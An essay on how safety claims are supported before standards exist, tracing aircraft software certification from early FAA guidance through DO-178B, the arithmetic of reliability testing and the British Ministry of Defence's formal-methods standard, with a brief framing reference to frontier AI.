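# Making safety claims before the relevant standards exist

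## What a safety claim is and what a standard adds to it

A safety claim is a statement to a regulator, a customer or the public that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Manufacturers usually support such claims by citing a standard, a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements or guidance for common, repeated use. New technologies often have no such standard. Engineers put digital computers into airliners, and later into the brakes and steering of cars, before any committee had settled how to show that software was safe. Companies then put driverless cars on public roads with a similar lack of standards. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now publish claims about the safety of their models while committees are still drafting the standards.

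How much a missing standard matters depends on what it would have added to a safety claim. People who study aircraft software have done much of the careful work on what standards add.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, argues that all safety certification, however a country or industry organises it, comes down to checking an argument that evidence about a system justifies certain claims about its safety. In Rushby's example of a fire in an airliner's cargo hold, with a few details added here, the claim might be that such a fire will not bring the aircraft down. The evidence might be tests in which an automatic system detected fires and put them out, plus records of who wrote and checked the system's software. The argument is the reasoning needed to establish the claim from this evidence. It has to show that the test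 fires were like real ones, that the system will have power when a fire starts, and that it will not go off by itself and cause new trouble. The argument tends to grow with the design, because every device that removes a hazard can fail and can introduce new hazards.

The test fires are evidence about the product, and the records are evidence about the process of making it. The difference matters a good deal for software, because software standards rely heavily on process.

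According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an argument also relies on context (definitions, and limits on where the argument applies) and assumptions, neither of which it proves. For example, an engineer who shows that a design eliminates every hazard on a list is still assuming that the list was complete. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) also calls for developers to make their claims explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a customer learns very little from a bare "it is safe".

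### Two routes to certification

A developer can write all this down in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A common definition also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sensibly removes those words, since a document can be a safety case and still be a bad one. Rushby mentions the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in 2006, whose safety case an independent review found worthless.

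The other route is to follow a standard, in which a committee has already listed the processes to follow, the documents to produce, and the tests and reviews to carry out. The applicant submits the results as evidence, and regulation generally supplies the claim. According to Rushby, the committee worked out the argument connecting the two when it drafted the standard. Its members were in effect building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. They debated what evidence would justify the claim, then published the list of evidence, usually without the argument.

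In a NASA project that began in 2012, Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the guidance for aircraft software. For some of its objectives (the things a developer must show), they found no reason in either the document or its supporting material. Asking the drafters would not have helped much. The committee had attempted a comprehensive rationale, but although its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, they could not agree why. They disagreed even more about which objectives should apply to less critical software. Holloway and Graydon concluded that such reasons are difficult, "perhaps often impossible, to discern after the fact". This supports Rushby's point that the argument goes unrecorded. It also suggests that Rushby is a little generous to committees, since this one may have had several partial arguments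 and never a single one to record.

The gap causes trouble when a developer wants to use a different method from the one the standard requires. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178B (the 1992 edition) requires tests that meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which roughly means that they must exercise the code's branching logic thoroughly. A developer might offer a mathematical proof instead. The regulator may accept a substitute that serves the same intent, so someone has to work out what that intent was. The obvious purpose is thorough testing, but Rushby finds two others. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements and measure coverage on the code, so the rule also forces them to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that corresponds to no requirement. A substitute that delivered only thoroughness would lose both benefits.

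Rushby compares standards with safety cases without choosing between them. A standard draws on accumulated experience and sets a solid minimum. But it changes slowly, and its requirements may be too strict for a particular system in some places and too lax in others. Where they are too lax, nobody may notice, because the evidence only has to satisfy the standard. A safety case can fit one system exactly and may cost less, but its author works more or less alone, without the reviewers and trained people that an established standard has. Before a standard exists, a developer has only the safety case and must work without that support when the technology is least familiar.

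Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments for AI into fixed standards. They argue that a safety case should stay flexible and specific to its setting. But if Rushby is right, committees do something similar whenever they write a standard, and much of the damage comes from leaving the argument out of the standard.

### Kinds of standard

Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* uses the definition of a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which requires both consensus and approval by a recognised body. A company's own safety policy is therefore not a standard, however detailed it is.

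A prescriptive standard specifies the methods and steps a developer must use. A goal-based standard specifies what the developer must show and leaves the method open. Rushby treats DO-178B as the model of a goal-based standard, but its coverage criterion is hard to read as anything but a prescribed method. The two labels therefore probably describe tendencies more than distinct types.

Voluntary standards often have more force than the name suggests, although no law obliges a developer to follow them. In aviation, the law requires a safe aircraft, and the regulator recognises a means of compliance, which is an accepted way of showing that a product meets the legal requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for DO-178C in an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which describes "an acceptable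 means, but not the only means". An applicant who chooses this means must follow it in all applicable respects. Under the European regulator's equivalent, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and the agency must approve it product by product. These conditions probably help explain why, by Holloway's account, compliance with DO-178B was the primary way to win approval for about two decades.

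Legislators can make a standard mandatory by citing it in a statute. Roberts and Ziosi describe a softer version in the European Union, where following certain European standards will create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, meaning authorities will assume the product complies unless something shows otherwise. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards.

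Contracts have some of the same effect. A buyer with a large share of a market can change how its suppliers behave by insisting on certification, though Roberts and Ziosi expect this to work less well for general-purpose AI, whose customers are spread over many industries. Standards also matter in negligence suits against manufacturers, which depend largely on whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. A published standard is natural evidence of what reasonable care involves, even where it does not bind the judge.

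Committees can also publish provisional standards. ISO issues Technical Specifications when the work is still under technical development or immediate agreement on a full standard is out of reach. It issues Publicly Available Specifications to meet urgent market needs, and within six years it either converts them into full standards or withdraws them. An interim standard gives developers something to follow and reduces the risk of premature codification, which means fixing requirements in a standard before there is good evidence that meeting them makes a system safe.

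### Why testing alone cannot fill the gap

A developer with no standard to follow can sometimes support a modest safety target by running the system until everyone is satisfied, without making a safety argument. This approach fails for the most demanding targets, as a short calculation shows.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a program that fails on each input with the same small probability $p$ and receives $K$ inputs an hour. The chance that it runs for $t$ hours without failing is $(1-p)^{Kt}$, which for small $p$ is very nearly $e^{-Kpt}$. Write $r$ for $Kp$, the failure rate per hour, and the chance of a clean run becomes

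$$P(\text{no failure in } t \text{ hours}) = e^{-rt}.$$

Now suppose a tester has seen $t$ hours without a failure and wants to claim that the true rate is below $r$. If the true rate were $r$ or worse, so clean a run would have had a probability of at most $e^{-rt}$. To make the claim with confidence $C$, the tester needs that probability to be no more than $1-C$, which gives

$$t \ge \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{r}.$$

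Under the zero-failure rule, the tester needs about $3/r$ failure-free hours for 95% confidence, because $-\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly 3. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about $4.6/r$ hours.

A claim of less than one failure in a thousand hours therefore takes 3,000 clean hours, or about four months. Aviation authorities want something closer to one catastrophic failure in a thousand million hours, and to show that takes 3 thousand million hours, about 340,000 years of running. Ten thousand copies in parallel would still need 34 years, and Butler and Finelli reckon that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system. A single failure along the way raises the 95% requirement to about $4.7/r$, even if nobody touches the software. (The same arithmetic lies behind the enormous numbers of test miles that people quote for driverless cars.)

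Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. The chance that it survives another $t$ hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another thousand.

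Regulators have approved aircraft whose software they could not fully verify. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) quotes Brian Perry of the British Civil Aviation Authority, who conceded that the authority could not rule out errors in the Airbus A320's software: "It's not satisfactory, but it's a fact of life."

All these figures are optimistic because the rule holds only under conditions that are hard to meet in real tests. The most important condition is that the tests resemble actual use. A program's reliability depends on its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict it in one environment from measurements in another. For example, a million hours of testing in calm weather may provide very little evidence of how reliable a program will be in a storm.

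The system must also stay the same. When an engineer fixes a fault found in testing, the fix may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except to run the new version for a long time without a failure from the fix. Strictly, the count of failure-free time restarts from zero. Repeated testing and fixing doesn't reach a demanding target either. In one command and control system, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130, because the faults that cause frequent failures are removed first and the rare ones remain.

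The derivation also assumes that the failure rate is constant (a varying rate would need even more testing) and that somebody recognises a failure when it happens. This last assumption matters more than it used to. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that fast, cheap computers now allow very long simulated tests, but that the doubt is then about whether the test set-up and the means of judging its answers can be trusted.

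So confidence in a rate like one in a thousand million has to come mostly from what people know before testing starts. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, to conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer essentially has to believe it at the outset. Grounds for such a belief might include a simple design, small changes from a trusted predecessor, or a development method with a good record. A standard can help with the last of these, but less than one might like. If a method has succeeded in all of $n$ projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put its chance of succeeding next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is about 92% after ten successes.

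Building on earlier work by Littlewood and others, Rushby combines evidence from process and testing. The chance that software fails is no more than the chance that it is imperfect, multiplied by the chance that it fails if it is imperfect. Careful development lowers the first chance, and testing bounds the second. On this reading, nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and typically want tests to show fewer than one failure in a thousand demands. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on how the developer built and checked it. There is little hard evidence on how much confidence this can justify. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the engineers who depend on IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, still could not agree on what following its recommended practices lets anyone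 claim about the result's dependability.

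## Aircraft computers before and under the first software guidance, 1970s to 1985

In 1972 NASA flew a converted fighter, the F-8C, with a computer from the Apollo programme linking the pilot's stick to the control surfaces. According to *An overview of NASA's digital fly-by-wire technology development program*, it was the first aeroplane to fly with a digital computer as its primary means of control and no mechanical backup. NASA could accept that risk for a test pilot. A company putting computers in an airliner needed the FAA's approval, and through the 1970s the FAA had no guidance on what would justify approving software.

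### How the FAA approved a novel design

The approval of a new airliner starts with its certification basis. As Rushby describes the process, the regulator consults the manufacturer, decides which regulations apply to the aircraft and adds any special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance. A special condition is a rule the regulator writes for a particular design because the general rules do not adequately cover a novel feature. It is meant to make the aircraft as safe as the general rules make other aircraft. A regulator can write one without waiting for a standards committee, which is useful when a technology is new. But a special condition can require a computer to be safe even if nobody knows how to show that it is.

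The general rules already covered failures of automatic flight controls. Hitt, Webb and colleagues reproduce them in a handbook for the FAA's certification engineers, *Validation of Digital Systems in Avionics and Flight Control Applications* (1983). Pilots had to be able to disengage an autopilot quickly, and a malfunction could not put hazardous loads on the aircraft, assuming that the pilots began to correct it within a reasonable time. If an aircraft relied on an automatic system for its stability, the pilots had to be able to counter a failure by switching the system off or overriding it, without exceptional skill or strength. None of these rules mentions software. A manufacturer could meet them by showing that the pilots could cope with a computer failure, which is much easier than showing that the computer would never fail.

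The FAA certified the Boeing 767 in July 1982, a few weeks before issuing its first circular on software. The 767 had digital computers for its autopilot and flight management, but its pilots still moved the ailerons, elevators and rudder through cables and hydraulics, so they could usually take over from a faulty computer. Relying on pilots to take over is harder to justify for automatic landings in poor visibility, when they have very little time to do so.

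The FAA could see that pilots would not always be able to take over from the computers. Its *Engineering and Development Program Plan Advanced Integrated Flight Systems (AIFS)* (1978) predicted that airliners of the early 1980s would use computers to improve stability and reduce loads on the structure, and that airliners from about 1985 might depend on them completely. The FAA proposed to develop "tentative standards as the technology is applied", along with material for special conditions. The plan listed "methods to guarantee fault-free software" among the unsolved problems. The schedule also included a software failure rate, due in October 1979, that engineers could use like a hardware failure rate.

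Manufacturers were more confident. *Methods for the Verification and Validation of Digital Flight Control Systems* (1980) reports that industry agreed the essential technology for assuring these systems was available, but that government lacked the criteria and experience to certify them. The major manufacturers were already offering digital flight controls on new models, so they had an obvious interest in this view. Even if they were right about the technology, each still had to show that it had used the technology well.

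So a great deal depended on negotiation. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design Analysis* (1982) urged manufacturers to reach early agreement with officials on the methods of analysis, the assumptions, and which functions were critical. The final decision rested on the technical judgment of FAA pilots and engineers. This let the FAA deal with unforeseen designs, but it did not produce consistent answers. The rules dealt mostly with one subsystem at a time, and Hitt and colleagues report that "various interpretations" had developed of what the rules required and of whether a manufacturer should show compliance by analysis, test or simulation.

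### Where one in a thousand million came from

The FAA had for years judged aircraft systems mainly by whether the aircraft could survive a single fault. In 1970, as systems became more complex and more critical, it began requiring manufacturers to consider combinations of faults as well. Under the new rule, the worse the consequences of a failure, the less likely it had to be. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable". The rule gave no number for this, but the FAA's 1982 circular defined it as a probability of around $10^{-9}$ or less per hour of flight.

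Rushby reports two ways to derive this figure. One starts from the lifetime of a fleet. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of a type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. The fleet then flies

$$100 \times 3{,}000 \times 33 \approx 10^7 \text{ hours}.$$

Suppose also that each aircraft has ten systems, and that each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, which makes 100 possible catastrophic failures. If regulators do not expect any of them during the life of the fleet, the combined rate should be no more than about one in $10^7$ hours. Each failure's share of that is

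$$\frac{1}{10^7} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}.$$

The other derivation starts from the accident record of the aircraft that came before software-intensive ones. They had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. To keep the same level of safety with the same 100 possible failures, each can have a rate of at most

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}.$$

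The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the same round guess of 100 possible failures. In the fleet calculation, "not expected" is true of each kind of failure separately, since each has about a 1% chance of happening during the fleet's life, but not of all 100 together. If all of them occurred at exactly the permitted rate, the fleet could expect one catastrophe during its life and would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding one altogether.

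The fleet calculation also depends on fleet size. Rushby points out that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands, and that these aircraft fly more hours a year and stay in service longer. By the same reasoning, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need a target of $10^{-10}$. The accident-record calculation avoids this problem, but it sets the target at the safety level of an older generation of aircraft, which later aircraft have improved on. It is probably closer to how the figure originated, since the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) traces the numerical criteria to data on past accidents and hazardous incidents. European guidance keeps the figure because it has become commonly accepted as an aid to engineering judgment, and it is hard to defend as anything more exact.

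### Why software had no number

Engineers could at least calculate whether hardware met the target. They drew a fault tree, which traces a catastrophe down to the individual part failures that could combine to cause it, and they knew from service records roughly how often the parts failed. If two independent computers each have a $10^{-5}$ chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is $10^{-10}$, so a manufacturer can meet a very strict target with fairly ordinary parts. The calculation is only valid if the failures are independent. The FAA noted in 1982 that the most common problem in the analyses it received was that they did not handle independence properly, for example where two systems shared a power supply or cooling.

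This kind of calculation does not work for software. A program does not wear out, so there are no worn-out copies from which to calculate a failure rate, and the zero-failure rule makes it infeasible to measure the rate directly by testing. Duplication does not help much either, because two computers that run the same program contain the same mistakes and can fail at the same moment. A manufacturer might ask separate teams to write different versions, but Johnson and Butler cite findings that programmers working separately tend to make the same kinds of mistakes.

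The FAA admitted in its 1982 circular that neither it nor the industry had identified a valid way to put a probability on software errors, three years after its planners had hoped to have a failure rate. By 1988 the FAA no longer treated this as a temporary gap. It wrote that it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that might remain after development and testing. It also told engineers to ignore the complexity of the software when they judged whether a system was complex, because the FAA dealt with software by other means. A manufacturer could therefore calculate that a flight computer met the $10^{-9}$ target without giving any probability for mistakes in its program. The FAA relied on DO-178 for those mistakes.

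### What DO-178 asked for

RTCA, then called the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, is a non-profit whose volunteer committees write recommendations for American aviation by consensus. *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a set of Boeing slides, dates its first software committee to May 1980. A European group started work the same year, and the two wrote common guidance. Before they had finished, *FAA Certification Criteria for Critical and Essential Digital Systems* (Treacy, 1981) set out the FAA's recommendation, in October 1981, of a software design method based on the committee's proposals.

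The FAA dates DO-178 to November 1981, and RTCA's own web page on the document, *DO-178()*, also gives 1981. Elliott dates it to January 1982 and Rushby to 1982. The most likely explanation is that the committee finished in November and printed copies followed in the new year.

DO-178 set out procedures for verifying, validating, documenting and maintaining software. Verification means showing that a program does what its specification requires. Validation means showing, in conditions as realistic as possible, that the system also does what its users need. Hitt and colleagues found no complete consensus on either definition. The amount of checking depended on whether a function was critical, essential or non-essential. A function was critical if its failure could prevent safe flight and landing, and essential if its failure could significantly reduce safety or the crew's ability to cope.

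In Elliott's account, DO-178 was a collection of best practices whose intent applicants were supposed to meet. It contained no specific objectives and no guidance on how to do this. Its main benefit was to give manufacturers and regulators a common basis for discussion and to connect software checking with the aviation regulations.

One of the committee's few very specific recommendations was that each memory component hold the program's identification in its first few locations. According to Hitt and colleagues, designers of fault-tolerant computers objected that this tied programs to fixed places in memory. They needed designs that could move programs around in order to meet the regulators' own safety targets. If the designers were right, this was a small case of premature codification, because a sensible rule for keeping track of software got in the way of a method for making it safer.

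The FAA recognised DO-178 in a short circular on 3 September 1982. An applicant could use DO-178 "as a means, but not the only means" of getting software approved. This wording let the FAA endorse an untried document without forcing every manufacturer to adopt it. But the circular did not explain how good an alternative had to be, or who had to show that it was good enough. Unlike the 2017 circular, it did not specify how much of DO-178 an applicant had to follow. The FAA also reserved the right to publish its own categories of criticality, which would override those in DO-178.

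Four days later, in the circular that gave a numerical probability for "extremely improbable", the FAA wrote that DO-178's recommendations "should be followed" for software in essential and critical functions. A manufacturer who read both circulars would reasonably have concluded that the FAA expected it to use DO-178, and that any other method would mean negotiating case by case, as before.

Another open question was whether the FAA had to recertify everything in a computer when an airline changed a non-essential program that shared the computer with a critical one. Many airlines intended to modify their programs after delivery. Some groups argued that only changes to the critical software should require recertification. Hitt and colleagues thought the question needed more research, since a change to one program could affect another through the data they exchanged.

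### The Boeing 767 engine incident

In 1983 a United Airlines 767 glided without power for four minutes after its pilot had to shut down both engines. According to the account that Johnson and Butler quote, the computerised engine control had been running the engines relatively slowly to save fuel, ice built up, and the engines then overheated. The account is second-hand and one sentence long, and it does not establish how much the software was to blame.

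If the account is right, though, engineers had good reason to be worried by the incident. The computer may have been working, with its program doing exactly what the specification required, but the specification was wrong for icing conditions. In that case, checking the program against the specification would not have revealed the problem. Rushby distinguishes correct software, which meets its written requirements, from perfect software, which would meet the requirements its designers should have written. He adds that most software errors come from the requirements.

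A twin-engined airliner is safe largely because one engine can keep it flying if the other stops. Here the same control logic, in the same weather, apparently led to the loss of both engines. The FAA had anticipated this danger in its 1982 circular, which listed any part of an engine control system that affects all engines at once as an example of a critical function.

### The 1985 revision

By Elliott's account, people in the industry quickly agreed that DO-178 needed revising. The document did not cover the software development process, and manufacturers could not tell which documents the authorities wanted to see. A new RTCA committee started work in 1983, and RTCA issued DO-178A in March 1985.

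Elliott describes the new version, DO-178A, as quite different, with rigorous requirements for how companies developed software and recorded their work. The FAA's *Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics Document RTCA/DO-178A* (1986) lists quality assurance and configuration management (tracking which version of everything is in use) as additions. DO-178A also defined a "software level" for each system, which the FAA could tie to how critical the system was. The FAA kept the "not the only means" clause.

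More detail did not end the disagreements. Many new companies were starting to write aircraft software, and Elliott reports that they lacked the experience to know how to satisfy DO-178A. Projects failed because applicants and authorities misunderstood each other, and practice differed widely between regions. Elliott names no projects and gives no numbers, so it is hard to know how common this was. But the account fits what Hitt and colleagues had found two years before DO-178A came out, and it suggests that experienced engineers and regulators still had not written down much of what a company needed to know.

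Johnson and Butler's more basic objection was that certification under DO-178A relied mostly on evidence about process. They quote Mike DeWalt of the FAA, who explained that FAA reviewers would pick one function, such as control of the left aileron, and follow it all the way through testing and configuration management. Such a check gives good evidence of whether a company followed its own process, but much weaker evidence about the functions the reviewers did not pick.

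## DO-178B, a British interim standard and formal methods, 1991 to 2014

RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published DO-178B on 1 December 1992. Companies had struggled to work out how to meet the previous edition, and the new one gave them a list of objectives. Twenty months earlier, the British Ministry of Defence had issued an interim standard for software in military equipment. The Ministry required formal methods, in which engineers use mathematics to specify a program and prove that it meets the specification, while RTCA only allowed them.

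### Objectives graded by severity

DO-178B requires more checking of software whose failure would be more serious. Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if a function stopped, malfunctioned or did something unintended. The worst outcome determines the level assigned to the software that performs the function. Rushby gives the number of objectives at each level and the failure rates that regulators tolerate.

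| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: no continued safe flight and landing | $10^{-9}$ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: the crew may be unable to cope | $10^{-7}$ | 65 |
| C | Major | $10^{-5}$ | 57 |
| D | Minor | not stated | 28 |
| E | None | not stated | none |

An objective states a result and leaves the choice of method to the developer. As Brown, Delseny and colleagues explain in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a developer writes high-level requirements, refines them into detailed requirements and an architecture, writes the source code, and turns it into the program that runs on the aircraft. After each step, the developer must show by review, analysis or testing that the result complies with the output of the previous step. Other objectives concern the checking itself, such as whether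 the tests covered every requirement and exercised enough of the code.

Developers still had to produce many plans, specifications and test records, but each one now served as evidence for a particular objective, which made it easier to see why the authorities wanted it. For some objectives, someone outside the development team has to do the checking, and the higher levels require this for more objectives. Apart from these independence requirements, Level A differs from Level B by only one objective, modified condition/decision coverage.

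### A worked example of the coverage criterion

A decision in a program is a true-or-false expression, and its conditions are the simplest true-or-false parts of that expression. Under modified condition/decision coverage, the tests must make the decision and each condition true at least once and false at least once. They must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the others stay fixed.

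Suppose a requirement says that an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it slow down after landing, may deploy when both main landing gear struts are carrying weight, and at no other time. The program computes "left AND right", and three tests are enough:

| Test | Weight on left strut | Weight on right strut | Reversers may deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
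| 3 | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left strut, and the outcome changes, so the left strut affects the outcome independently. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the right strut. A decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests, compared with $2^n$ to try every combination. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

If the programmer typed OR instead of AND, Level B testing could miss the mistake. Level B only requires tests that make the decision come out both true and false, and the faulty program would pass if the tester tried weight on both struts and then on neither. At Level A, the tester has to show that each strut affects the decision on its own, which requires a test with weight on only one strut. The faulty program would then allow the reversers to deploy when the requirement forbids it, and the tester would find the mistake.

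The example also illustrates the two less obvious purposes that Rushby found in this objective. If the requirement had said only that the reversers may deploy "on the ground", a tester could not know what should happen with weight on one strut, and somebody would have to write a requirement as detailed as the code. If an engineer had left in a switch for maintenance work, so that the code read "(left AND right) OR switch", no test based on the requirements would turn the switch on, because no requirement mentions it. The coverage measurement would reveal the gap, and the team would have to justify the switch or remove it.

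According to Brown and colleagues, DO-178B says that coverage analysis is meant to detect inadequate tests, inadequate requirements and unused code, so Rushby's complaint that the intent of such objectives goes unstated is a little unfair in this case. It is harder to find a reason why software that could destroy an aircraft must meet this criterion when software one level down does not have to.

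### How correctness could lower a failure rate

Regulators tolerate a hundred times fewer failures at Level A than at Level B, but the objectives are all about whether the software is correct, and a developer at Level A just provides more evidence that it is. Rushby asks why more evidence should make failures rarer, and says the question has received "scant attention".

The answer Rushby favours, which Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood introduced, is to treat the evidence as bearing on whether the software is perfect, in the sense that it would never cause a safety failure. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but an assessor can attach a probability to it, and more evidence of correctness should raise that probability. Since perfect software does not fail, the chance of failure is the product that Rushby uses to combine evidence from process and testing:

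$$P(\text{fails}) = P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{imperfect}).$$

This would let a regulator accept careful development in place of some testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the usual nuclear target of fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. If nuclear regulators accepted that careful development had cut the chance of imperfection to one in ten, tests would only have to show fewer than one failure in 100, which takes about 300 demands without a failure.

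In aviation the same formula gives an implausible result. Because aviation regulators rely entirely on how the developer built and checked the software, a target of $10^{-9}$ would require them to believe that the chance of any imperfection in a Level A program is one in a thousand million, which Rushby doubts. The software involved in known incidents had flown far fewer than a thousand million hours, so the true failure rate of recent software may be around $10^{-7}$ per hour or worse. Aircraft software is also tested extensively as part of the whole aircraft, which might plausibly keep the chance that an imperfect program fails below $10^{-3}$. Dividing $10^{-7}$ by $10^{-3}$ suggests that a Level A program has about a one in ten thousand chance of being imperfect. Rushby offers this as a rough sketch, and it mixes failures per hour with failures per demand.

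The idea explains why more evidence of correctness should help, but not how much. Nobody has measured how far the extra objective at Level A reduces the chance of imperfection, and a factor of 100 seems a lot to expect from it. The current edition, DO-178C, warns against inferring a failure rate from a software level. Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend that warning in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They object to the common assumption that a program is equally likely to fail on every run. In one of their examples, a program keeps a count that returns to zero after 65,535, so it works 65,535 times and then fails on the next run. Their objection is a reason not to estimate $P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect})$ from tests, but it is a much weaker objection to the idea of a probability of perfection.

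### The Ministry of Defence requires proof

Formal methods offer a more direct way to show that a program is correct. Engineers describe the program in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and analyse the description. They may use software to help construct a proof, which covers every case instead of one at a time, as a test does. Or they may use a model checker, which explores every possible behaviour and produces a counterexample if one breaks the rules.

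Williams explained two limits of proofs in *Formal Methods in the Development of Safety Critical Software Systems* (1992). Nobody can prove that a mathematical specification captures what the customer wanted. A proof about source code also does not guarantee how the running program behaves, unless somebody has verified the compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

The Ministry of Defence was working on its standard during the 1980s. On 11 April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods should be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The draft came out in May. It required developers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally, and several defence companies tried to get the Ministry to withdraw it, according to *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022).

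The Ministry of Defence went ahead with the standard on 5 April 1991 but called it interim. *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), usually known as Interim Defence Standard 00-55, covered all safety-critical software in defence equipment. It also covered the tools used to develop and test that software if a hazard analysis showed that they were safety-critical too. By Williams's account, developers had to write each specification in both English and mathematics and check that the two agreed, for example by building a prototype. They then had to verify the design against the specification, by formal proof or rigorous argument, and the code against the design. The Ministry had made at least one concession by dropping the 1989 draft's list of eight approved methods.

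In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, Amey (2004) remembers industry representatives queuing up at the launch of the interim standard to say that it would not work and should not even be tried, without suggesting anything better. Amey blames this partly on a "guru effect", in which managers turn for advice to the few experts who get good results from the existing methods, and those experts have little reason to recommend a change that would undermine their position. This may well be true, but Amey also had an interest in the debate, having worked for Praxis, a company that specialised in formal methods.

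The companies' argument about cost was reasonable. Williams reports that the Ministry's own studies found proofs expensive and perhaps too immature for large systems. Britain's nuclear regulator had meanwhile insisted on formal verification of the Sizewell B reactor's protection software, which had about 100,000 lines of code. According to Jones and Thomas, the work ran from 1989 to 1993, cost £7 million and occupied more than 80 people at its peak. A review attributed much of the cost to translating the specifications into mathematics by hand, which was necessary because the American supplier had written them informally. So the Sizewell B experience also supports starting with a formal specification, as 00-55 required.

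### What happened to the British standard

The Ministry made the interim standard mandatory for SHOLIS, a system Praxis built to advise a ship's crew whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe in the current wind and sea. In Amey's account, proof found more errors per hour of work than traditional activities such as unit testing. Proofs about the specification also revealed subtle flaws before anyone had written code. Nobody reported an error in sea trials or early use. A few problems did appear late, some of them in requirements that the mathematics did not cover, such as the need to keep working while someone removed and replaced circuit boards.

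SHOLIS showed that a company could follow the standard at a tolerable cost, which critics had denied. An ordinary contractor might not have managed this, because Praxis had unusual expertise and SHOLIS advises people rather than controlling a machine. The Ministry got this evidence only after it had made formal methods compulsory. That fits the definition of premature codification fairly well, although the interim label allowed the Ministry to change its mind.

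The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* replaced the interim version on 1 August 1997. Jones and Thomas report that it kept the requirement for formal methods and added examples from SHOLIS. It was more flexible about less critical software. According to Escher Technologies, a software verification company, formal specification was mandatory at the standard's two highest integrity levels, and developers could justify leaving out some techniques at the lower levels.

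The Ministry of Defence then changed its approach, replacing 00-55 with a goal-based standard, 00-56. According to a catalogue record, an interim edition of 00-56 superseded 00-55 on 17 December 2004. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) gives 29 April 2005 as the date when 00-55 was declared obsolete. The two dates are compatible if the Ministry published the replacement first and retired the old standard a few months later.

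This gave contractors more freedom but too little guidance. People had expected 00-56 to explain how to develop and buy safety-related software, but Jolliffe writes that such guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts. Contractors turned to civil standards or kept using the old 00-55, which was still one of the most downloaded defence standards years after the Ministry had abandoned it. The Ministry itself had stopped prescribing formal methods by the time it reissued 00-55 in 2014. Jones and Thomas say the new edition recommended civil standards, including DO-178.

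The Ministry's experience suggests that contractors can resent detailed requirements and still miss them after they are removed. A goal-based standard requires each contractor to build its own argument for safety, and many apparently wanted a worked-out method to start from.

### Formal methods as an alternative in DO-178B

DO-178B was more cautious. It left some methods out of its main text because of "inadequate maturity" or "limited applicability". Victor Carreno of NASA quoted the passage in an email of May 1993, after a colleague asked about other standards that required formal methods. Under DO-178B, a developer could use such methods to satisfy one or more objectives, but not as a substitute for the whole set. The standard did, however, state that the most thorough use of formal methods could be equivalent to exhaustive analysis.

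In practice, developers found it hard to get credit for a proof. Rushby points out that much of DO-178B's language about verification used the word "test". A developer who had proved that a program had some property might therefore have to test for it too, and pay for both.

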